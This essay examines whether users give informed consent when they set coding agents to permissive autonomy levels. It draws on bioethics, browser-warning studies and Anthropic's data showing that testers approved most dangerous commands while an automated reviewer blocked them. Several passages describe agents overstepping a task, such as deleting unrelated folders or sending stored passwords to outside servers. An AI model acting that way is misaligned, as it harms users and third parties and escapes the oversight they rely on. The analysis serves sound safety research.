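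In 2000, Batya Friedman, Edward Felten and Lynette Millett adapted medicine's conditions for informed consent to online services. Their model's goals are disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, with minimal distraction. Everyday Ethics' *Model for Informed Consent Online*, a summary for designers, recommends putting users "in control of the 'nuisance factor'" and describing choices by their potential effects instead of their technical mechanisms. A designer following that advice would write "The agent can erase any file you can erase" instead of "no sandbox; no approvals".

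Minimal distraction conflicts with the other goals. A vendor cannot fix a poorly informed choice of autonomy level by asking users for approval more often, because that leads to approval fatigue.

### Agreeing to actions that nobody has specified

People always consent to an action under some description. A patient who agrees to "removal of the appendix" has not agreed to whatever else the surgeon might do in the operating room. Autonomy levels are described far more broadly. "Run commands without asking" covers both a harmless test and a command that erases the user's home folder. When the user chooses the level, neither the user nor the vendor knows which commands the agent will run.

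On a literal reading, the user agreed to every action that fits the description, and so consented to losing the home folder. Limiting the agreement to actions the user foresaw would exclude almost everything an agent does, because people delegate partly so that they don't have to foresee each step.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, doubt that users can give informed consent to an agent when even its developers may not fully understand how it decides. In their example, an agent planning a trip to Vietnam chooses flights, hotels, insurance and cancellation terms for reasons the traveler cannot follow. They ask whether the traveler has genuinely consented to these choices.

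By analogy with medicine, a user could consent to an autonomy level by knowingly accepting that the agent may do something nobody predicted. Bioethicists generally accept that people can consent to an experimental drug even though its side effects are unknown because the science is at an early stage. Some philosophers also think a patient can validly consent while knowing that they understand the treatment poorly. Consent is harder to defend if the vendor knows which failures are common and the user does not, because the vendor could disclose those failures.

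### Blanket consent in biobanks

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for future studies. They cannot describe those studies to donors because nobody has designed them yet, and returning to each donor before every study is often impractical. *'It is an entrustment'*, a study of biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, sets out several kinds of consent that researchers and ethicists have proposed in response. The right-hand column here adds the closest equivalents among autonomy settings.

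| Kind of consent | What the donor agrees to | Closest autonomy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study, described in advance | Permission prompt for one action |
| Multi-layered | Categories of use that the donor opts into or out of | Rules that allow or block classes of actions |
| Dynamic | Case-by-case decisions through a digital interface | Manual mode |
| Broad | Future research under continuing oversight | Automatic approval with a sandbox or an automated reviewer |
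| Blanket | Any future use | Bypass mode |

The difference between broad and blanket consent matters most here. Both involve a single agreement to unknown future uses. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), broad consent typically limits the kinds of research allowed and includes safeguards such as ethics committee review or a right to withdraw. Usage varies, though, and *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, an American survey, used "blanket consent" for an arrangement that included committee review.

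*Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* reports that revised US rules on research with human subjects, in effect since January 2019, permit broad consent, the version with safeguards, for storing identifiable samples and data and reusing them in research. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes blanket consent as "carte blanche", which may be voluntary but is not informed. It allows that people may see blanket consent as justifiable where the risk is minimal and protection and oversight are sufficient. Bypass mode on an ordinary computer meets neither condition, since the risk can be large and the mode removes most of the oversight.

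An experiment on egg donation suggests that the public also treats the validity of consent as a matter of degree. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), about 220 people judged the consent of a woman donating eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, they rated her consent at 6.49 on average when she had specific information, 5.79 when she had broad information and 4.87 when she had none. These ratings are opinions about validity, and most people might judge more strictly if the donor stood to lose something later. Still, they suggest many people would accept an open-ended agreement based on general information.

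Users of agents are exposed to more kinds of damage than biobank donors are, but have a better chance of noticing it and stepping in. A donated sample has already left the donor's body, so later studies mainly threaten the donor's privacy, whereas an agent acts on files and accounts that the user still needs. But users can watch an agent work, and the task may be over in an hour, while broad consent can last up to 30 years in Europe.

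### What the user waives

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent serves to waive particular obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled way. For example, people are normally obliged not to cut each other, and a patient waives that obligation so that a surgeon can operate. Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and they reject the assumption behind much of this debate that consent improves as it becomes more specific.

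According to a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), heart surgery requires a stricter standard of consent than taking a pulse because the patient waives more. Manson and O'Neill therefore want consent rules to focus on "the obligations and expectations to be waived" instead of demanding ever more information. They also criticize treating information as a substance that a doctor pours into a patient. Patients draw their own conclusions, misunderstand and become skeptical, so a doctor has to communicate with the particular patient.

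The waiver account helps with the problem of unspecified actions. Someone who works on another person's computer would normally follow several norms: ask before changing things, keep to the assigned task, leave private data where it is and report honestly what they did. Selecting bypass mode, by itself, waives only the norm of asking first. If the user then asks the agent to fix a failing test, the agent may edit the relevant file without asking, but the user has not agreed to let it delete an unrelated folder. Deleting the folder would be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for, even though the autonomy setting did not block it.

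A warning need not list every command, but it does have to make clear which norm the user is setting aside and what that norm protected them from. Permission prompts are one of the main ways users can catch overreach before it happens. Once the user waives them, the agent still has no permission to exceed the task, but less prevents it from doing so. Many users could miss this, because "the agent will stop asking" sounds like a matter of convenience.

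Manson and O'Neill answer the worry about protection by saying that patients have to rely on intelligently placed trust, supported by a working system of accountability, because they often cannot work out the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. Users of agents are in a similar position, but they have little on which to base such trust unless vendors publish how often their agents overreach. Accountability also helps less when the damage is permanent, since a complete log of the agent's commands would show how a folder was lost but would not restore it.

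### Why notice is not enough

Privacy law has long relied on consent by notice, in which a company publishes its terms and treats a click or continued use as agreement. The legal scholar Daniel Solove criticized this approach in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that people do not read the notices, that those who do often misjudge the risks, and that too many companies collect data for even a careful reader to keep up. Some harms also arise only when someone combines pieces of data that were harmless separately, so people cannot weigh those harms when they disclose each piece.

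Solove's point about combination applies to agents. A user might let an agent read all the files in a project and later let it contact an outside server. Each permission seems reasonable on its own, but together they allow the agent to send that server a password stored in one of the files. A permission prompt for either action would not reveal this risk.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described a "transparency paradox" in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). A notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long for people to read and understand, while a short one omits the details that matter. For example, Anthropic's September summary of accept-edits mode left out the deletion commands.

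Nissenbaum's alternative to relying on notice is contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context in which people shared it. An agent that copies a customer's message to a company's support team into a public bug report breaks those norms, even if the user allowed it to read the messages and post reports. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes disagreement about how well the theory fits agents. One instruction can lead an agent through many contexts at once, and the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

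Other scholars want to keep consent but change who has to prove it. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) describe a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever designs the consent process must produce reliable evidence that people understood the important terms, and a click would no longer count. If this standard applied to autonomy levels, the vendor would have to show that people who turned on full access knew, for instance, that the agent could delete files outside the project.

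### How demanding should the standard be?

A nurse can take blood from a patient who silently holds out an arm, but surgery requires a formal consent process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to be greater when an intervention has more risk or impact, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest or less supervision.

Four factors support a demanding standard of consent for the permissive levels. An agent can do severe and irreversible harm in seconds. Its decisions are opaque, so the user cannot judge it by questioning its reasoning, as they might with a contractor. The permissive levels exist to reduce supervision. Vendors have a conflict of interest because they gain when customers delegate more work.

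One argument for a modest standard is that choosing a software setting is more like buying a product than having surgery. In most commercial transactions, the law does not require sellers to disclose everything relevant and check that buyers understand it. Many users of coding agents are programmers who know what a deletion command does, and they can often restore earlier versions of their work. Adults are also allowed to take risks with their own property, and some may prefer to do so without hearing a full explanation first. Some bioethicists argue that informed consent is a patient's right and not a duty, so a patient can decline the details. Such a waiver is easier to accept if the person can withdraw it at any time.

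In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who act through an authorized delegate are exercising a right they already have, so someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. Their main target is websites that block agents, but the argument also counts against a vendor or regulator that makes delegation too burdensome, because that would restrict what people may do with their own accounts. The argument applies only if the agent stays within the scope the user authorized.

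If a programmer writes a small game on weekends and keeps a recent copy on another server, an agent's mistakes could set the project back by an evening or two at most. A demanding standard of consent might still require the programmer to pass a comprehension check before the agent could rename a few files, which would be more trouble than the risk justifies. A one-sentence warning about deletion and a working stop button would be enough.

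That conclusion assumes that the agent can reach only the game. In bypass mode with no sandbox or container, it can reach whatever the programmer's account can, perhaps including family photographs, saved passwords and the backup server. The programmer may think that only the hobby project is at risk, when everything on the laptop is. A modest standard is reasonable for the hobby project only if something confines the agent to it, or if the programmer knows that the agent isn't confined.

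Suppose the same programmer uses the agent at work, where it can change a production database, which holds the live records a company's service depends on. The programmer's skill is little help if a command runs before anyone reads it. If the command damages the data, restoring a backup could lose every order placed since the backup was made. The modest standard fails here because the harm may be permanent and would fall mostly on other people.

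The demanding standard does better because it would at least make sure the programmer knew what could happen. But even a programmer who fully understands the danger cannot consent to it for the company or its customers, so technical limits may matter more than a better warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about research on anonymized health records. The main risk there is a security breach, which few patients could assess, so good technical and legal protection does more for them than a consent form. If the agent's login could only read the database, the agent could not use that login to delete data. The programmer would then have much less to consent to, although the agent could still leak what it read.

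### People who never agreed

Most consequential work with an agent affects people other than the user. Colleagues copy the code it pushes, customers appear in the records it reads, and other people wrote the emails it searches. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders. They suggest that agents acting for several parties will need some form of group consent or negotiation, but these would not cover people who have never dealt with the agent.

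Under the delegation argument, an agent exercises only rights that the user already has, so the user cannot authorize it to do what the user may not do. An employee with permission to maintain a customer database has no right to take reckless risks with the records, and choosing a more permissive autonomy level does not give them that right. Pattison and colleagues accept third parties' privacy as a legitimate reason to restrict agents.

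Asking every affected person for consent would be unworkable. Societies change traffic rules, which affect accident rates, through public decisions about acceptable risk rather than by asking each driver to consent. An employer's rules can serve the same purpose on a smaller scale, as when OpenAI bars its own staff from giving Codex full access. Such rules can protect customers from a risk that an individual employee would have accepted.

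### Changing one's mind partway

Consent traditionally covers one action and ends when that action is done. Jenkins and colleagues explain why this model fits agents badly. In their example, a user asks an agent to reserve a table. The agent gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant. The first provider still has the address, even if the user would have preferred to deal only with the second restaurant. The user probably didn't think about failed attempts when agreeing to the reservation.

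Withdrawing consent is harder still. A user can normally interrupt an agent, but this only prevents later actions and cannot retrieve an email the agent has sent or code that colleagues have copied. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when several agents share a task, one may keep acting on consent the user has withdrawn, and that outside services may already have stored the user's data. Stopping can also cause damage, for example if the agent has converted only half of a database to a new format.

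*Ethical aspects of human biobanks* (2011), a literature review, found no consensus on what biobank donors can withdraw or at which point in a study they can do so. The right to withdraw is also useful only to donors who know what research is under way. Similarly, a user who leaves an agent running overnight has the right to stop it but doesn't see what it is doing, so they don't know when to use that right.

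*Contentment is not consent* (2026), an article on the rights of disabled people, argues that a person's objection counts even if they could not have given valid consent, because someone who refuses is only declining to let others act on them. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to stop an agent at once, without having to understand what it is doing.

Standing permissions also need to expire. Jenkins and colleagues note that an authorization may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for a task that looks identical. By autumn, a user who accepted a warning in the spring may have connected the agent to a bank account, and the vendor may have changed what the level permits. Asking again before every action would produce approval fatigue. The experts at the workshop considered asking only when an agent departs from its expected path, but did not decide where to set the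 threshold.

### Five tests for a level and its warning

These arguments lead to five tests. The tests should be stricter when the agent has more access, when nobody could undo the damage it might cause, and when that damage would affect other people.

1. Material risks stated: before the level takes effect, the vendor names the losses that could change a reasonable user's decision, including permanent ones.
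2. Risks understood: the vendor has evidence that people who choose the level know what the agent may do without asking and what it could destroy.
3. A real alternative available: the user can do the same work at a safer level without facing more prompts than a person could read with care.
4. Bounded scope: the agreement covers specified files, systems and a limited period, and extends only to risks that the user has a right to take.
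5. Revocability: the user can stop the agent at once, can find and cancel every standing permission, and knows in advance which effects will remain.

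## How well did earlier software warnings inform people?

Phones, websites and web browsers displayed prompts to accept risks long before AI agents did, and researchers have studied how people responded. Some studies measured whether people noticed or understood a warning, while others measured compliance, which means doing what the warning recommends. Compliance can keep a person safe, but informed consent depends on understanding, and people often comply with a warning they don't understand or ignore one they do.

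### Permissions granted before an app runs

In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as "Full Internet access", and had to accept them all or cancel. This list is the closest older equivalent of an autonomy level, because the user agreed once, in advance, to whatever the app did with its access. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 to find out whether the list informed them.

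The interviewers asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones and describe what they were looking at. Of the 24 people with usable results, four (17%) looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. This sample is too small for a precise estimate, but a similar share of survey respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Three of the interviewees who skipped the list said, without being asked, that they used to read it but had stopped.

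Comprehension was even lower. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, counting an answer only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But interviewees also did badly on the simpler question of whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose apps could do this said the apps could not.

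More often, people thought an app could send messages when it couldn't. Some, including one with some experience of writing Android apps, assumed that internet access or any permission under the heading "Phone calls" covered text messages. Felt and colleagues explain that nobody can tell what a permission leaves out without knowing which other permissions exist, and Android had more than 100. Users of coding agents have a similar difficulty with the name of accept-edits mode.

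The list helped some people. Five of the 25 interviewees had paid attention to permissions at some point and could correctly explain at least 70% of those they described. Five interviewees also gave details of apps they had refused to install because of the permissions. However, two of those five understood permissions very poorly, and one of the two could not describe any correctly.

### Terms that people accept unread

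In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested a longer kind of notice by asking 543 American undergraduates to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all the students (98%) missed clauses under which NameDrop would share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment.

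According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the researchers told the students that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate the site before its launch. The students may therefore have assumed that somebody at the university had checked the terms. But the result was similar among older adults. In a 2022 follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

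Most warnings about autonomy levels are far shorter than terms of service, so these percentages probably overstate how many users skip them. The vendors' documentation is more comparable to terms of service, and the NameDrop experiments give little reason to expect many people to read it.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

The best evidence that people do heed warnings comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing to people who had agreed to share their data. It measured the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a secure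 connection to the right site.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back most of the time at five of the six warnings, so people do heed warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which also shows how hard it is to infer attention from a click-through rate. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a person who turns back from one site with a faulty connection but visits another such site nine times. The same behavior would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. "Don't ask again" rules could distort approval rates for agents in the same way.

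Many SSL warnings are false alarms from badly configured websites, and a user who recognizes one may reasonably click through it. Some users evidently thought about the choice. When Firefox users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked the box that would have made it permanent about a fifth of the time. But nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, so they can hardly have read it.

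Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more information on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the "Technical Details". Claude Code users also have to click through from the notice about the auto default to read Anthropic's caution.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. The evidence is only suggestive, because Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did, and Akhawe and Felt did not verify that Linux users were more skilled. Still, it weakens the assumption that programmers will heed warnings because they understand computers.

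### Where the 90% figure comes from

A 2016 experiment supports a much narrower claim than the headline of Brigham Young University's news release about it, *People ignore software security warnings up to 90 percent of the time* (2016). In the experiment, reported in *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) paid 856 people online to watch a short video, describe it and copy a confirmation code to another page. At one of nine moments, a message from Chrome offered to remove unwanted software.

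The share of people who ignored the message ranged from 22%, when it appeared while they waited for a page to load, to 87%, when it appeared while they were copying the code. The headline figure is therefore the highest of nine results, rounded up, and it applies to a message that did not need an immediate answer. The researchers counted people as ignoring the message only if they clicked neither button. They counted "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message, suspecting that it was malware.

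In some older laboratory studies, 90% or more of participants continued past a warning. In a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt review, every participant who saw Internet Explorer's SSL warning on a library website continued past it. On a bank's website, 90% did, compared with 55% for the Firefox 3 warning. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The claim that people ignore over 90% of warnings therefore holds only for particular warnings in particular experiments.

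### Why repetition reduces attention

People pay less attention to a warning as they see it more often, an effect that psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain it as a sequence:

1. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it.
2. When the warning appears again, the brain compares it with the model, automatically and unconsciously.
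3. If they match, the brain responds less strongly, and the person relies on the memory instead of examining the screen.
4. Further matches make the model more stable, so attention keeps falling.
5. After a break, forgetting weakens the model, and attention partly recovers.

Because the comparison is unconscious, people can habituate even when they fully intend to be careful. An early brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) concluded that habituation was not due to laziness or carelessness. People also habituated to pictures of ordinary software, though less severely than to security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that the brain's response fell sharply at the second exposure.

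The same account predicts that changing a warning's appearance will slow the decline. A warning with a new color, symbol or animation matches the stored model less well, so the brain treats it as new and the person pays attention again. The model also stays weaker because the person never sees any one version often enough to learn it thoroughly.

Vance and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways. They first showed 40 different warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner, four times a day for five days, while tracking their eyes. Attention fell during each session and across the week, and recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance. But the participants saw 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, and had no real decisions to make about them.

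The other test took place on students' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card. They used a quiz to check that the students knew the rule, and warned them that they could lose course credit for breaking it too often. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky requests. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%.

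Boredom and growing confidence that nothing bad would happen might each explain part of the decline, but ignorance of the rule cannot. Each student saw a randomly chosen design, so boredom and confidence should have affected both groups about equally. The 21-point difference at the end is therefore good evidence that appearance matters.

In the group with the fixed design, the layout stayed the same but the listed permissions changed from app to app. Permission prompts for agents similarly show new commands in a familiar box. Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A user who has approved a run of harmless commands could miss a dangerous one for the same reason.

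### Compliance without comprehension

Varying a warning's design brings back attention but doesn't explain anything. Google's attempt to improve Chrome's SSL warning shows that attention and compliance can rise a lot without much gain in understanding. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted above all to help users make an informed decision or, failing that, to steer them to safety.

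Felt and colleagues replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". They also made the option to turn back a bright blue button, and the option to continue a gray link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". They call this use of visual cues to promote one choice "opinionated design".

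In a field experiment, users turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings and 58.3% of the redesigned ones. They turned back at 32.1% of warnings that used the new wording in the old design, so the wording added about one percentage point and the design added 26. When Google released the redesigned warning to all Chrome users, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

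Felt and colleagues tested comprehension with short online surveys that showed people the text of a warning, and collected 7,537 answers. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with the old text, but random guessing would give 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% identified bank statements as the information at risk, the same as with the old text. Most people chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. People correctly judged an attack more likely on a banking site than on a movie site, but they did so with both texts.

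Felt and colleagues wrote that they "ultimately failed" at their "goal of a well-understood warning". They had followed the usual advice and found that its parts conflicted, because brief, jargon-free text leaves little room for specific risks. Their study adds measurements to Nissenbaum's transparency paradox, which describes the same conflict.

The two halves of the study involved different people, so it does not prove that the same people complied without understanding. The survey respondents faced no danger and answered only to get free access to a website. Still, the new wording alone barely changed what users did, so better understanding is unlikely to explain the improvement. Most of the additional people who turned back probably did so because the blue button looked like the right choice.

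That may be good enough for a browser, because a user who turns back from a fake bank site keeps their money whether or not they know what a certificate is. But although the warning protects users who don't understand it, they haven't made an informed choice.

### What carries over to agents

The findings on habituation probably apply to permission prompts. The students in the app-store experiment saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day, and their refusals still fell by a third or more when the warnings' design stayed the same. In Claude Code's Manual mode, fixing and pushing a single test produces five prompts. Developers are also subject to habituation, but they may understand the commands better than students understood app permissions, so studies of coding agents are needed to measure the effect.

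The timing of a prompt should matter too. Participants in the Chrome experiment were most likely to ignore a message when they were in the middle of something else. Agent prompts are likely to arrive at such moments, because people often start an agent and turn to other work. However, an agent waiting for approval cannot proceed, so its user has to answer eventually, and a hurried "yes" is a greater danger than an ignored prompt.

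Users can't habituate to a dialog that appears only once, like the one for bypass mode, but they may bring habits formed by other warnings. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of these, 56% blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

The high compliance with malware warnings is less likely to carry over to warnings about autonomy settings. A browser shows a malware warning when a website matches a list of dangerous sites, and the list is almost always right. The user makes one decision about a specific site and usually loses little by turning back. A warning about an autonomy level covers perhaps thousands of actions that nobody has yet specified, most of them harmless. Heeding it means giving up the convenience of autonomy for all of them, and a user who ignores it may see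 no harm for months, which makes the warning look mistaken.

A vendor also cannot settle for compliance as easily as Google did. Turning back is nearly always the safe response to a malware warning, so a browser can recommend it to everyone. Whether bypass mode is sensible depends on what the agent can reach, as in the examples of the weekend game and the production database. Vendors could reduce the mode's use by making it harder to find, but people who turned it on anyway would still need to know what they were putting at risk.

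## Do users of coding agents examine what they approve?

In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence on whether people examine the commands they approve. It consisted of usage figures for Claude Code and an experiment in which testers encountered one dangerous command among many routine ones.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high means many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

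The approval rate is a weak measure of users' attention because most commands are safe. If five in every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a user who examined every request and never made a mistake would approve 99.5% of them, while a user who approved everything without looking would approve 100%.

The real share of dangerous requests is probably small. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it examines. By comparison, people who refuse 3% of prompts seem almost strict, although they may refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the agent choosing the wrong file.

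Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, which users reject 39% of the time, so users evidently don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. But users may reject a plan because they would do the work differently, and rejecting it is the usual way to ask for changes. A user could reject many plans on matters of taste and still fail to notice a command that deletes a database.

The 97% figure also leaves out the users least patient with prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

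Many others had written broad allow rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which run other code. A rule for `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that erases files or sends them to a stranger, so Anthropic regards these rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything. Only one or two users in a hundred had written only narrow rules.

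Users who allow every shell command probably realize how broad that rule is. Allowing `python` is also a broad rule, but users who do so may believe they have approved only the project's tests.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start a second copy of Codex with full access. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant interruptions. A lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, since these users work for the company that makes the tool.

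### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Measuring attention directly requires showing users a dangerous request and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer.

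The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked it in 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

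A product that stopped every command rejected by either the human or the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone would have stopped, and 76 points more than the human alone.

The testers rarely caught the commands that the reviewer model missed, which is where a second check is most useful. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it wrongly allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

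This calculation applies to the testers' actual behavior and is weak evidence of what a careful person could add. Anthropic conceded in its engineering article that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, but some of it could arise because testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts. Approval fatigue within the session can explain only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

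Some of those early misses probably happened because the testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, where they had no files or customers of their own to lose. They may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage, as some participants did in the older laboratory studies of browser warnings. People working on their own projects might check more carefully, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer, so the test environment is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

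The experiment also didn't measure how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Anthropic's earlier test on its own employees' work suggests that the reviewer wasn't doing this, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions there.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, about as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's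 advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems do their most dangerous work in manual sessions.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because they support its decision to make auto mode the default, and it published them in the announcement of that decision. Willison pointed out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

People catch far more when they know to look. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. The average player still missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved every command.

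Players also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. In ordinary work, dangerous commands are much rarer than one in three, so people this suspicious would mostly block harmless actions.

Players did best when the danger was visible in the command. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those in a group that included reading stored passwords and access keys. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, it runs a script defined in the project's configuration file. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed it just above the prompt.

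Approval prompts sometimes leave out information the user needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% among people who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. People who saw only the conventional prompt could not have learned, even by reading it more carefully, that a harmless-looking attachment contained data the user had said not to send.

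### What developers report about their own habits

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment found. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Another answer, chosen by 33.6%, was that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share for this last answer is probably higher, since people are reporting their own lapses.

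The interviews suggest that repetition, time pressure and frequent interruptions lead some developers to approve requests without examining them. One developer worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A developer who did read every request called it exhausting.

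Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference, so a vendor cannot treat a hundred clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

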